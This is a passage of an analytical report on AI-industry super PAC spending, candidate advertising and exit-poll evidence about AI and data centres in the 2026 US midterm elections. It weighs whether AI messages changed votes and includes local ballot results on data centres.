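| More than $2 million | Daily Caller News Foundation | American Mission |

These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The lowest covers one committee, and the $4.1 million figure may leave out the last payments before the election. The best estimate for the whole effort is $4.8 million. But if American Mission's money was separate from Building the Future's, the total would be closer to $7 million.

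Graham received 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one defeat can't establish that. The money arrived in the final weeks because Graham was already at risk of losing, so it would be associated with defeat even if it had won her some votes.

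### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future planned from the start to run ads about issues voters already cared about, such as economic opportunity and immigration, rather than about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it copied this strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which had used it in 2024.

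The network kept to this plan in its ad for Chris Gober, a Republican who ran for a House seat in Texas. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). This was a form of the race argument, but it did not mention AI or claim that rules would slow developers down. American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the ad. Gober won his primary, but the ad combined the China message with his loyalty to Trump, so we can't tell from his win which message worked, if either did.

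Other ads had even less to do with AI policy. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, quoted Trump's praise for her. Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. In New York, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. Public First's Democratic arm replied that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

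No one seems to have published a count of how many of the networks' ads mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of their Texas ads did not mention it explicitly. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject nationwide. The Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026* (2026) collects ads from ten groups and could be used to make a count, but it omits some digital ads and was last updated in June.

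The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 political ads, costing $137 million, that were made at least partly with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). This widely reported total includes ads on any subject, not just ads about AI.

Smaller groups did campaign openly on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, criticised Republicans' record on AI in four states. Some candidates also campaigned on the issue. Andrews called for more protection for children online, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, promised to halt data centre construction. Abdul El-Sayed linked AI to jobs and the cost of living, and called for a ban on superintelligence.

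These campaigns are better evidence about AI messages than the networks' ads, and one of the results is hard to explain by the national swing. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, who lost in a year when his party did very well. The group's message may have contributed, but so may local issues, his opponent's campaign or the amount of advertising. The group also spent over $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana who lost too, but the national swing could explain his defeat.

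Some strategists concluded after the election that the race argument had failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate "in places that it really needed to". Her view is notable because it goes against her own side's message, but she offered no data to support it. Voters could have found the argument convincing and still voted against Republicans because of prices.

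### Three authors of state AI laws

Of all the candidates, three state legislators running for the House knew the most about detailed AI rules. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, Scott Wiener designed California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel sponsored Colorado's AI act. Public First supported all three. Wiener and Rutinel won, while Bores lost his primary in June.

Bores ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of these figures, probably because the counts cover different payments. The network supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him, although Miller and colleagues write that he was "buried by Big Tech's coffers".

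Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected strict AI rules. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted regulation could choose either man. Some of the most prominent ads were about immigration enforcement and billionaires. A Bores win would have been equally poor evidence that voters liked the RAISE Act.

The race may have influenced the industry more than voters. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees strongly objected. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

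Wiener's victory is weak evidence of how AI policy affects votes because his San Francisco district is safely Democratic. At most, it shows that writing a contested AI law did not stop him from winning there.

Rutinel's race is more informative. He won Colorado's 8th district, a swing seat, and Miller and colleagues report that he made his work on AI law central to his campaign. The issue did not prevent him from winning, but Democrats gained in many places that year, including where candidates said little about AI. Colorado's AI act also isn't mainly about frontier models, so his win is weak evidence of support for rules on them.

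Comparing Rutinel with other Democrats would tell us more. If Democrats in similar districts gained 6 points on average since 2024 and those who campaigned on AI rules gained 8, the extra 2 points might be due to campaigning on AI, although those candidates could also differ in experience or funding. Three authors of state laws are too few for a useful comparison, but researchers could include every candidate who discussed AI policy in their ads.

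Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, doubted that voters had particular AI rules in mind. He said they "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). They felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. A candidate could appeal to that feeling without explaining an audit or an incident report.

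### What the exit polls found

In the NBC News exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it will help. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Of this combined 56%, 65% voted Democratic.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The networks have shared exit polling in past elections, so this may not be independent confirmation.

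According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, the NBC question covered "AI and data centers", but Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. The difference matters because someone worried about water or electricity bills could call data centres crucial without having any view on frontier AI rules.

The NBC question also let voters call many factors important, and AI ranks much lower when they have to choose between issues. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Mills gives no sample size or question wording, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Other polls also put AI low on the list. Only 6% of voters named it among their top two issues in The Argument's poll before the election, and Wisconsin voters in a Marquette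 poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Many people apparently wanted tougher treatment of the AI industry but chose their candidate for other reasons. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Why the answers do not prove that AI caused the vote

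The exit poll could have produced the same figures without AI changing any votes, if Democrats were simply more worried about AI. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 voters had decided to vote Democratic before they heard anything about data centres. If 364 of them and 196 of the other 450 later called data centres a crucial or major factor, that group would make up 56% of voters, and 65% of it would have voted Democratic.

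Voters may also adopt their candidate's views after choosing the candidate, as Gabriel Lenz found with Social Security in the 2000 election. Someone who already planned to vote for Hinojosa could hear her attack data centres, come to agree with her, and sincerely tell an exit pollster that the issue mattered.

Voters had plenty of other reasons to vote Democratic. CBS News called the election "a referendum on Mr. Trump" and reported that people with negative views of the economy favoured Democrats. Most voters also disapproved of his tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. Among people in CNN's voter poll who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 98% disapproved of Trump's presidency, 62% called government corruption crucial to their vote and 59% said the same of the cost of living. CNN did not offer AI as an answer when it asked about the nation's top issue,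 so the results don't measure how AI compared with other issues.

How Republicans voted is a further reason to doubt that AI messages changed votes. Most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News, but they still voted predominantly for Republicans. The issue did not outweigh their party or their other concerns.

The best evidence that AI did matter comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

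That adjustment rules out the simplest explanation, that opponents of data centres were just Democrats. But anger at Trump, who strongly supported data centres, could still have turned voters of any party against both the buildings and his party's candidates. The survey also measured intentions nearly three months before the election. It suggests that data centres may have helped Democrats, but the title's claim that they did is too strong.

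Figures from interested groups add little evidence. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but a party can have an advantage on an issue that decides few votes.

No randomised test of advertisements about AI from the 2026 campaign seems to have been published. A campaign could run such a test by showing an advertisement about AI in randomly chosen areas and a different advertisement elsewhere, then comparing the results.

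### Votes on actual rules

Voters in some places voted on data centres directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

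These results are consistent with AI's low rank among voting issues. A person who would never choose a senator because of AI can still vote against a data centre in a ballot question without giving up a preferred candidate or party. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

The measures ranged from bans and temporary halts to limits on energy use and advisory votes. Nearly all the contests went against development, so the wins alone can't show which type of measure voters preferred, though the margins might. The places that voted were also not typical of the country. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 contests, and such measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised. None of the measures described in these reports would have required an AI developer to test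 a frontier model, hire an auditor or report an incident.
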